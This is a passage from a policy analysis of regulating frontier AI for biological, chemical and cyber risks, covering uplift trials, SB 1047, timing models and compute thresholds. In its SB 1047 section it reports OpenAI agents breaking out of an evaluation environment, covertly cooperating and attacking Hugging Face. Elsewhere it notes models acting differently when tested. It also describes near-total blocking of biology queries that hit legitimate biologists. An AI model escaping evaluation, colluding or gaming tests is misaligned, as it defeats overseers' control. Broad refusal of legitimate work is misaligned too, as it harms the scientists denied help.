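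Outsiders have checked little of this. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that the next version of the model probably stayed below the higher threshold. But it objected that the finding may rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk.

### Why the results differ

Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, tested novices on biology problems at a computer, in effect a companion to the Active Site trial. They found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also reported that the largest gain on any single test was about fourfold, so the 4.16 figure probably compares odds rather than percentages of correct answers. On three of the four tests with expert scores,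 novices with models beat the experts, who had worked without AI.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Written plan | Off | Average score 63% with Opus 4, 25% without |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | Classifiers off | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer tasks | On | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
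| Anthropic, April 2026 | 28 biologists with doctorates, including 6 without a model | Written protocol | Off | 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |

The most likely reason one novice trial found a large effect and the other almost none is that the first tested written answers and the second tested lab work. A model can answer a written question, but it can't do the lab work for a novice, who may not notice that something has gone wrong in time to ask about it. The age of the models can't explain the difference, because the trials used many of the same ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Safeguards can't explain it either, because they were on in the trial with the large effect, where 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

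Novices also used the models ineffectively. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone often did better than the novices they were assisting. That gap should shrink as people gain practice, so a trial with inexperienced users may understate how much the same model will help them in a year or two.

The evidence is less clear for experts. Anthropic's chemistry testers benefited more from Mythos 5 the more they already knew. But several biology testers of Mythos Preview thought it helped most in the fields they knew least, though one pointed out that people are also worst at spotting errors in such fields.

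Small samples explain some of the remaining confusion. In Anthropic's protocol trials, people using the older Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors (5.6) than people using Opus 4.6 (6.6). The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, but with only ten people in each group, the difference may be due to chance. The improvement with Mythos Preview could also be due to chance, but this is less likely because the gap is wider.

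Together, the trials support a rule that treats help with biological planning as a real and growing capability, but they don't show that a novice with a chatbot can make a weapon. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, before any of the Mythos models existed, so its modest result offers little reassurance about the models a law passed now would cover.

### Small models for biological design

All of these trials tested general-purpose models. Biological design models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of text, and they predict or propose sequences with a desired property. Drug researchers use them to look for new medicines, but they could in principle also help someone look for a more harmful toxin or virus.

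Protein models can be very small. In one part of Anthropic's June tests, Claude had to train one within 24 hours on a single graphics processor. A compute threshold, which identifies frontier models by the amount of calculation used in training, would not cover a model that small. The FRONTIER Act's definition requires broad training data and general output, so it would probably exclude even a large protein model.

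General models now compete with specialised ones. In the same series of tests, models had to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 outperformed a basic application of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. On an RNA design task, Mythos 5 performed about as well as the best of 57 people from the American biotechnology job market. Anthropic calls both tests early indicators, "necessary but insufficient" for judging whether a model could design something dangerous.

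Design is also only one step. MITRE pointed out that good biological data are scarce, and that working out what a sequence will do in a living organism is slow and technical. The tools take skill to use, though general models can increasingly provide that skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher who used Claude to build a system for generating and improving molecules based on animal venoms. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the collection of molecules also included paralytic compounds. Anthropic's filters let most of the work through because the company had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons.

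This case suggests that a narrow rule could focus on how well frontier models build and operate small design models. Regulators could test this more easily because only a few companies make frontier models. They would struggle to find every small design model, and most of those are ordinary research tools.

### One label for four kinds of weapon

Most public research on CBRN uplift concerns biological weapons. In 2025 Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes. In April 2026 it had two chemical weapons experts question Mythos Preview. The June trial of Mythos 5 compared seven chemists using the model with three using only the internet. The chemists with the model did significantly better, but a control group of three is too small to support much of a conclusion. Separate expert testers rated the model's help as close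 to a specialist's in a few areas. The model also made arithmetic errors and couldn't solve the problems of producing a weapon at scale.

There is almost no public evidence about what AI adds to radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it ran no internal tests for them. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested the company's models since February 2024, but it shares only high-level figures and guidance with Anthropic, which does not publish the results. This secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of what a model got right could help someone build a weapon. But it also prevents legislators without access to classified briefings from checking whether the danger is real.

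The obstacles to each kind of weapon also differ. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely and a chatbot can't supply. The scale of the feared harm varies too. When Anthropic asked experts to explore the worst cases, it set the threshold at more than 3,000 casualties for chemical attacks and at an event significantly worse than COVID-19 for biological ones.

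Grouping biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under one label works for a list of prohibited purposes, since helping someone build any of them is plainly unacceptable, but it is a poor basis for a capability threshold. If heavier duties begin only when tests show a dangerous ability, each kind of weapon needs its own test, and only biology now has a reasonable collection of public ones. A narrow rule could name biological weapons now, add chemical weapons when larger trials exist, and leave testing AI models for nuclear capabilities to the agencies that hold the relevant secrets. Anthropic's June 2026 framework lists biological weapons and drops the other three, a choice consistent with the evidence.

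### How biology differs from cyberattack

Evaluators can measure a model's cyber ability quickly and cheaply. A run on AISI's hardest cyber range took a few hours and about $50 of computing, and evaluators can give every new model the same test. Active Site's biology study, by contrast, needed eight weeks, a laboratory and 153 people to produce one imprecise result about models that are now out of date.

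Real attacks are a second source of evidence on cyber risk, but there is very little comparable evidence for biology. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes criminals who broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and a Russian espionage operation with more than 20 targets. Its five biology cases all involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. In one, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work at a military institute to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. In another, a researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models to plan bird flu experiments, and the models gave mostly clerical help. Those experiments could assist vaccine research or produce a more dangerous virus.

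This ambiguity makes it hard to learn from small incidents. A company that finds its customer files for sale knows it has been attacked, but someone reading a research proposal often can't tell whether it is part of a weapons programme. Anthropic points out that even a deliberate release can resemble a natural outbreak. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic responded to this uncertainty by launching Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. That restriction also affected legitimate biologists.

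In its 2026 threat assessment, which the same post cites, the US intelligence community judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Scientists in those programmes already have the laboratories, materials and practical skill that the Active Site novices lacked. The trials with experts are therefore more relevant to them than the trials with novices, and the expert trials are where Anthropic has become less sure of its models' limits.

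Defence against a new pathogen is also slower than defence against a software flaw. A software company can sometimes release a fix within days of learning about a flaw. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, but the virus was spreading the whole time. Deaths in an epidemic are also irreversible, whereas a computer network can often be restored from backups.

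In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI rejects waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong safeguards should be. The case for acting early is stronger for biology than for cyberattacks, where early incidents are usually survivable and informative. But acting early also removes the most obvious way to find out that a precaution was unnecessary, so a biology rule depends far more than a cyber rule on someone paying to run large laboratory trials and repeat them as the models improve.

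## When to regulate a danger whose arrival date is unknown

Legislators who regulate AI before there is proof that it can help someone start an epidemic have to guess which dangers to write into the law, but if they wait for proof, it may come from an epidemic. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the best-known description of this problem long before modern AI. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but usually don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, as Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming".

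*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a young technology's effects are hard to know because the technology keeps changing form and its effects appear only after people have built it into products and used it widely. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, traced the later loss of control to entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale. He doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He wanted decisions that people could reverse and correct, so that they kept some control over a technology after it matured.

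Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. AI models improve from month to month, but major laws typically take years and evidence of risk emerges slowly. A government may entrench rules that don't work if it acts on thin evidence, or leave people exposed if it waits for conclusive evidence. The reviewers also have trouble keeping up, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to publish an update between annual editions.

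Governments can remove some of this uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know how their models performed in internal tests and what safety problems came up, but keep much of this information to themselves. A law can require developers to disclose it, but disclosure won't provide the results of laboratory trials that nobody has run or show what next year's models will be able to do.

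### Anthropic's forecasts against the record

Anthropic put dates on its warnings, so they can be checked against what happened. In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that models could already supply some of the difficult steps in a biological attack, though "incompletely and unreliably", based on a six-month study with biosecurity experts (Amodei 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that models would "fill in all the missing pieces" within two to three years unless safeguards were put in place. He was also concerned about large-scale misuse in cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology, which Anthropic suspected might be possible, but he presented no comparable study of those fields.

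By October 2024 Anthropic was giving cyber and CBRN risks equal weight. It repeated its earlier warning that models might pose real risks in both areas within two to three years, said those risks were now substantially closer, and said governments should act within eighteen months. Counted from the July 2023 testimony, the forecast covers July 2025 to July 2026. The eighteen months ended in April 2026.

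The forecast about cyberattacks was right and on time. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign that used Claude Code 26 months after the testimony and announced Mythos Preview after 32 months, in the last of the eighteen months. The company deserves somewhat less credit than those dates suggest, because "might pose real risks" is an easy forecast to meet, and the eighteen months were a deadline for governments, so the close match with Mythos Preview is partly luck. Anthropic also built the model that fulfilled its own prediction, although Epoch AI's outside review supports the part about exploits.

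For biology, the 2023 forecast had not come true by April 2026. The forecast was about what would happen without safeguards, so the fair test is a trial with them turned off. In Anthropic's 2025 trial every participant made critical errors, and in the April 2026 trial no biologist with a doctorate produced a complete protocol. In June 2026, a month before the three years were up, Amodei still placed biological risks in the future. A weaker version of the forecast does hold. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. But a developer may be unable to rule this out either because the model is dangerous or because the test is poor.

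So a danger that Amodei treated more briefly arrived before the one he stressed most. Two forecasts are a very small sample, but they suggest that legislators should trust a developer's sense of general timing more than its ranking of the dangers. A 2023 law confined to biology would not have covered Mythos Preview, but Amodei's list of testing priorities would have, since it also included cyber and radiological misuse.

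Amodei's 2023 testimony fits poorly with his later account of his position. In 2026 he defended the years of disclosure-only policy on the grounds that earlier legislation would probably have missed the main risks. Yet in the testimony he compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes, and suggested that legislation could require every new model to pass safety tests before release, even if this slowed AI development substantially. He did not yet have such tests. He described the science of testing as being in its infancy and asked Congress to fund it.

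### The veto of SB 1047

California nearly enacted early rules in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million, and expensive modifications of such models. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, placed the covered models just beyond the flagship models of the day. The bill defined "critical harms" as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, similar damage from a model acting with little supervision, and other harms of comparable severity.

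Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent it. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. Outside audits would have begun in January 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

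Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but objected to the bill's design. He argued that covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. Finally, he thought the bill lacked an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

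Commentators disagreed about how much the bill demanded. Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, a newsletter article in favour of the veto, called it sweeping and noted that hardly anyone had debated its rules for data centres, which would have had to check the identity of large customers. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards mostly required developers to write, publish and follow a policy. Both descriptions fit parts of the text. Developers would have written their own protocols, but under the ban on unreasonably risky releases, a court would have decided whether a protocol was good enough.

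Some of Newsom's objections have held up better than others. He was right about small models in biology, where a design tool far below the bill's threshold could be dangerous. In cyberattack, the jump in capability came from frontier models, which the bill targeted. His point about high-risk settings has held up worst, because the 2025 espionage group used an ordinary commercial programming tool. His demand for better evidence was reasonable in September 2024, when Anthropic itself still considered the CBRN uplift small, but no bill could have met it at the time.

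By 2026, the bill's duties would probably not have mattered much for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic tested the model and held it back without being told to. The release ban would mainly have constrained a less careful company with an equally capable model.

The duties might have mattered more in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action to understand what had happened. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Newsom's officials concluded that the attack did not trigger SB 53, the milder law that California passed a year after the veto. SB 1047 defined a reportable incident to include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the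 request of a user", if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The attack closely fits the description of autonomous behavior, but OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether it demonstrably raised that risk. The bill's ban on unreasonably risky use would have helped less, because it exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and the agents had escaped from an evaluation.

A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would, very roughly, have sped up state policy by two years. For disclosure rules, the delay was closer to one year, because SB 1047 would normally have taken effect in January 2025 if signed in September 2024, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. SB 53 does not require audits or shutdown capability, so the delay for those requirements is still growing.

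The delay did allow some preparation. Newsom convened an expert working group after the veto, and SB 53 is described in a California State Senate press release as turning the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Legislators also knew that delay was risky. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly quoted a warning that sudden leaps in capability could make it impossible to reduce the danger later. The consequences of the delay look modest so far, though perhaps as much through luck as judgement. One serious incident fell outside the reporting rules, and some audits never began.

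### The cost of acting too early or too late

A simple model with invented numbers shows what the argument about timing depends on. In this model, c is the loss from each month a rule is in force before the danger exists, such as delayed products and wasted paperwork, and h is the loss from each month the danger exists without a rule. F(t) is the probability that the danger has arrived by month t.

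Suppose that legislators plan to start the rule in month t and consider postponing it by a month. If the danger has not arrived, which has probability 1 − F(t), they save c. If it has, they lose h. Postponing pays as long as c × (1 − F(t)) is greater than h × F(t), so the cheapest date is the one at which the two are equal:

F(t) = c / (c + h)

If starting a rule a month too late does nine times as much harm as starting it a month too early (h = 9c), the rule should start when the probability that the danger has arrived reaches 1/10. If the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time over the next 36 months, that happens after 3.6 months. Legislators should therefore act while there is still a 90% chance that they are early. Waiting for proof makes sense only if acting late does little harm compared with acting early.

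The exact date matters less than the formula suggests. Starting in month 3.6 has an expected cost of 16.2c. Starting immediately costs 18c, which is hardly worse, while waiting until month 18, the midpoint, costs 45c. Other assumptions move the date a long way:

| Assumption | Probability at which to act | Best date |
|---|---|---|
| Base case, h = 9c | 10% | 3.6 months |
| Early and late months cost the same | 50% | 18 months |
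| The rule prevents only a third of the harm | 25% | 9 months |
| It prevents a third of the harm and costs twice as much | 40% | 14.4 months |
| There is a 50% chance that the danger never arrives | 10% | 7.2 months |
| Harm is irreversible, h = 100c | 1% | About 11 days |

The third and fourth rows show the case against SB 1047 in numbers. A badly aimed rule prevents less of the harm, so legislators lose less by postponing it. Amodei's complaint about trivial requirements that consume most of the compliance effort applies to both rows, since such a rule costs more and protects less. If waiting also leads to a better draft, the best date to regulate is later still.

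The last row illustrates the case for acting on biology before the evidence is complete. Suppose an engineered epidemic would cost 10,000c and, once the capability exists, there is a 1% chance of one each month. Then the expected cost of each late month is 100c. Amodei adds that attackers may have a stronger advantage over defenders in biology than in cyberattack, which would raise h further. But nobody has measured the 1% or the 10,000, and an advocate could justify immediate rules against almost any imaginable catastrophe by making them large enough. The model is therefore more useful for identifying assumptions than for proving them right. Rules can also do lasting damage if they delay a vaccine or drive a line of research out of a country.

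If a reliable test in month 3 found no danger, arrival would be equally likely at any time over the remaining 33 months, and the best date to start the rule would move from month 3.6 to month 6.3. If officials could detect the danger the moment it arrived and start the rule the same day, waiting would cost nothing. But each month of delay after arrival costs 9c, while the best fixed date costs 16.2c in total. Waiting for the danger to appear is therefore better only if officials can detect it and respond within 1.8 months.

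### How much time a rule has

A limit on access to a dangerous model also has a deadline, because attackers can switch to an open-weight model with the same ability once someone publishes one. The time left for the limit to do any good is the number of months until that happens, minus the months needed to detect the danger and act on it.

The illustration below uses AISI's recent observation that open-weight models catch up in about five months. It bases the speed of a statute on California's record. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 and that SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, about 23 months later. The other numbers are assumptions. The last column multiplies the months of delay by 9c, as in the base case.

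| Route | Months to detect | Months to act | Months left | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statute at California's pace | 1 | 23 | −19 | 216c |
| Emergency statute | 1 | 6 | −2 | 63c |
| Trigger already in law | 1 | 1 | 3 | 18c |
| Trigger already in law, with tests before release | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9c |

A statute drafted after the danger appears comes too late to limit access, even if legislators move several times faster than California's did. It could still require better security or incident reports, which remain useful after open-weight models catch up. A trigger enacted in advance leaves a few months to limit access, but with a two-month delay it costs slightly more than starting the rule on the best fixed date. The trigger clearly costs less only if testing happens before release. If testing costs a tenth of c each month, it adds about 1.8c over the average wait of 18 months,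 bringing the total to 10.8c.

That advantage depends on the test working. A one-in-ten chance that the test misses the danger for a year adds another 10.8c, which raises the trigger's total above the fixed date's. The case for a narrow rule therefore depends heavily on the quality of the tests. If they are poor, a legislature that fears being late would do better to set a date and accept that the rule will probably take effect early.

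Governments can act faster by intervening without a new law. In the summer of 2026, the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government then asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9. These requests show that a government can act before the five-month deadline. But without a published threshold, officials are free to choose when to intervene and against whom.

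### Ways to prepare without imposing the full rule

Collingridge's preference for correctable decisions suggests passing the legal framework early but delaying its heavy duties. Several tools do this, but all are open to the objection that people can misread, weaken or ignore the trigger for those duties.

If-then commitments, like those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, are the most developed approach. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued in 2024 for using them as a basis for AI policy, and Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The commitments differ. OpenAI commits to halting further development of a model that reaches the highest level in its framework until the safeguards are adequate. Meta commits to not releasing a model at its second-highest level and to stopping development at the highest. Amazon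 commits to withholding a model from the public until the company has reduced the risk.

These commitments led companies to add safeguards in 2025, and they require little of them while models remain harmless. They are also easy to get around. A developer may misjudge whether a model has reached the trigger, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Its policy may also have no trigger for the danger that arrives. Cyber operations, for example, were still "under assessment" in the version of Anthropic's policy that Bengio and colleagues summarise. A developer can also rewrite its threshold, as Anthropic did for biological weapons in 2026 when its models were approaching the old one, or ignore the commitment altogether. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, and no standard outside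 audit exists to catch the lapses.

A law can impose the same structure by making duties begin at a capability threshold. The company then can't soften the wording on its own, and a court can punish it for ignoring the duty. How much this deters companies depends on the penalty. SB 1047 would have capped the civil penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if the computing cost $100 million. A company months ahead of its rivals might have been willing to pay that, although the attorney general could also have asked a court to stop the violation.

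Mistakes in a trigger are harder to fix once it is written into law. SB 53's reporting duty did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and California can't amend the law as quickly as a company can edit its policy. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier AI regulation in the summer of 2023 for two Washington research centres, thought it premature to write mandatory tests into law because experts had not agreed on any. They suggested that developers first report the tests they already ran, and that regulators turn the best of these into requirements over time. Publication would help outsiders notice when officials ignore a result, but the White House has kept its own framework for evaluating frontier models private.

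The wording of a trigger also determines what happens when test results are ambiguous. Duties can begin once tests show that a model is dangerous, or they can begin unless tests show that it is safe. An ambiguous result leads to no duties under the first wording, and to duties that may prove unnecessary under the second. If acting too late does nine times as much harm as acting too early, the second wording is better, because regulation is then justified once the probability of danger exceeds 10%, and most ambiguous results will exceed that. But this is hard to reconcile with the demand that a narrow rule act only on measured evidence. For biology, where tests are slow and rarely conclusive, legislators may have to choose between the second wording and that demand.

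Periodic review is a way to update triggers that go out of date. SB 1047 required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by January 2027 and every year after that, and the old definition would stay in force if the agency did nothing. An early version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power. According to another analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments replaced it with an annual report that only recommends changes to the legislature. This protects companies from an overreaching official, but it makes every update wait for legislation. Even an annual cycle is slow when open-weight models catch up in five months, so the review should at least be able to start early when a new kind of test or incident warrants it.

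If the danger never arrives, a permanent rule goes on costing c every month. A sunset clause would end that cost, but the law may expire just when it is needed. An eighteen-month sunset on a law that took effect in October 2024 would have ended it in April 2026, the month in which Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A divided legislature could also let a law lapse without deciding that it was unnecessary. To reduce these risks, the law could let the costly restrictions expire on a set date but continue testing and reporting, so that a later legislature has current evidence when it decides whether to restore the restrictions. Alternatively, the law could extend the restrictions automatically if any model has crossed the threshold in the previous year, though this gives opponents of the law a reason to attack the test.

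Early capacity building places the smallest burden on developers. Toner and Fist proposed a registry in which developers would report the computing power, test results and safety practices behind each frontier model. The office that ran it would be a "seed crystal" for a larger regulator if one became necessary. Amodei's 2023 request for government research on measurement had a similar purpose. In the model, such work keeps c low and shortens the time needed to detect a danger, and it remains useful whichever danger comes first. Trained staff are also the best protection against misreading a trigger, because they can notice a dangerous result that a fixed test would miss, but they can't make anyone act on it. A registry that imposed no duty beyond reporting would have given officials more information about Mythos Preview in April 2026, but Anthropic would still have decided whether to release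 it.

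## Which models and companies a narrow rule would cover

A capability threshold is useful only if someone is required to run the tests, so a law must specify which developers it covers before anyone knows whether their models are dangerous. Legislators can choose these developers by the computing power used to train a model, the size of the company, what the model can do in tests, or what people use it for.

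Use is the weakest basis for rules about weapons and cyberattacks. A rule on uses can guide a bank or hospital that wants to obey the law, but someone building a weapon is already committing a crime, so lawful users would do most of the new paperwork. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that such rules burden developers too, because compliance costs discourage customers from adopting AI. Most laws and proposals for frontier models therefore combine a compute threshold with a measure of company size.

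### The scope clauses

The table gives the main thresholds. Compute is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three state laws with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of the House released in June 2026, and finds that these definitions are largely the same. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group.

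| Text | Training compute | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10^26 | As in California |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million in yearly revenue; upper tier over $500 million |
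| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years; "very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
| ARI | At least 10^26 | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year |

Unlike the other figures, the EU's 10^25 is a presumption that can be contested. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model above that figure poses "systemic risk", but the developer can argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate models below it.

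*House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, shows that the draft act has two revenue thresholds, though press accounts give only one or the other. A company that has trained a frontier model becomes a "frontier developer" above $50 million in revenue and a "large frontier developer" above $500 million. In the state laws, only the upper tier has a revenue condition.

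The sponsors turned the frontier part of the draft into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in July. The introduced text prints its compute threshold as "10✖26", which is 260, but the drafters clearly meant 10^26. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor.

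The compute column alone is a poor guide to which text has the broadest coverage. Suppose a startup has $30 million in yearly revenue, spends $150 million a year on training and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. ARI's blueprint would cover it in full. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act would put it in their lowest tier, and the draft act and Anthropic's framework would not cover it. Anthropic's framework would exclude it, despite having a compute threshold a tenth of ARI's, because its financial thresholds are much higher.

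David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, predicts that the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put today's leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He is right that 10^25 is no longer the frontier. But under the June framework, a startup could pass the compute threshold and still have no obligations until its revenue or spending reached the scale of a large company. His complaint is stronger over the long term. The framework adjusts its revenue figure for inflation, but if AI revenue keeps growing faster than prices, the rule will cover more companies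 every year unless the agency that reviews the criteria annually raises the figure. Every text in the table would bind Anthropic and its largest rivals, so the choice of threshold matters commercially mainly to their smaller competitors.

### Counting the operations

A common approximation for the computing used to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from the work done for each parameter on each token: about two operations to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it. In models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only those.

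A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, takes about

6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 20% above the EU's and Anthropic's threshold and about an eighth of the threshold in the other texts. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, the developer would need to train the model on about 167 trillion tokens.

A developer could also avoid the lower threshold quite easily by training on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. This would reduce the total to 9.6 × 10^24, and the model would probably be only slightly worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to aim just below whatever threshold a law sets, and regulators to respond with intrusive audits of training records.

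The result also depends on what counts as training. After the main run, developers refine a model with further training, which Ball and Ramakrishnan put at 10 to 20% of the total in 2025. If the share is 15%, the smaller model's total with refinement included is 1.13 × 10^25, which puts it back above the threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts this refinement. Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases, such as training runs that fail and restart, computing used to generate artificial training text, and models that keep learning while customers use them. States with the same threshold could count training differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

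### What a compute threshold misses

Training methods improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations by using half as many next year, which would put the new model below the threshold. In a little over three years, a tenth as many would be enough.

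The FRONTIER Act handles this badly. It requires an official to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking improvements in efficiency into account, but it only allows the official to raise the thresholds. Raising a threshold exempts companies that would otherwise cross it merely because computing has become cheap. Covering a dangerous model that needs less computing than before would require lowering it. The annual review in Anthropic's framework could raise or lower the threshold, and both Anthropic and ARI expect to need a definition based on capability eventually.

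Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one, is a faster way to get a capable model below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If a 100-billion-parameter model generated all that text, at two operations per parameter for each token, that would add about 4 × 10^23. The total is about half of one percent of the threshold. A law could also count the computing used to train the large model, but lawmakers would then have to explain how distillation differs from training on web pages partly written by chatbots.

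Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does when it is used. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that worked through a problem at length before answering. It outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming, yet was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold. In AISI's cyber ranges, the same models also got further when the testers paid for more computing. An attacker with a large budget may therefore get more from a model below the threshold than an ordinary customer gets from a model above it.

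Small biological design models fall furthest below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Training a protein model with a billion parameters on a trillion tokens of sequence data would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/17,000 of the threshold.

These gaps are less serious for cyberattack when a new ability first appears. The jump in exploit writing in 2026 came from leading models, and if leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a threshold of 10^26 covers them. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to find the first dangerous model, though it works poorly for finding the copies that follow it.

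### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than models, for instance any company whose yearly spending on AI research or computing exceeds a set amount. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way because their risky products also change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so regulators could easily find them however the technology changed.

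Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some of the danger arises outside any finished model. A company may hold secret training methods worth stealing, or employ someone who sabotages its safety systems. Dangerous abilities may appear during training, before there is a product to test. A rule on the company could apply throughout development. They argue that its main purpose, at least for now, would be to let the government and the public learn what the risks are.

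A threshold based on company size misses a small company with a dangerous model, such as a distilled one. It also covers a large company whose models are all harmless, which fits poorly with the condition that heavier duties begin only on measured evidence of dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan can partly answer this second objection, because they propose using company size to decide which companies the rules cover and leave room for particular duties to depend on the model.

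The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers apply only to companies that meet thresholds for both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that sold nothing would stay out of them however much it spent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, mentions the startup Safe Superintelligence, valued at $32 billion. If such a company earned less than $50 million over three years, it would owe only the lightest duties. Anthropic's framework avoids this gap by accepting either revenue or spending. The bill adds together the figures of affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid the thresholds by dividing itself up. But it also counts money spent on security and evaluation towards the spending threshold, which is a small penalty for companies near the line that take more care.

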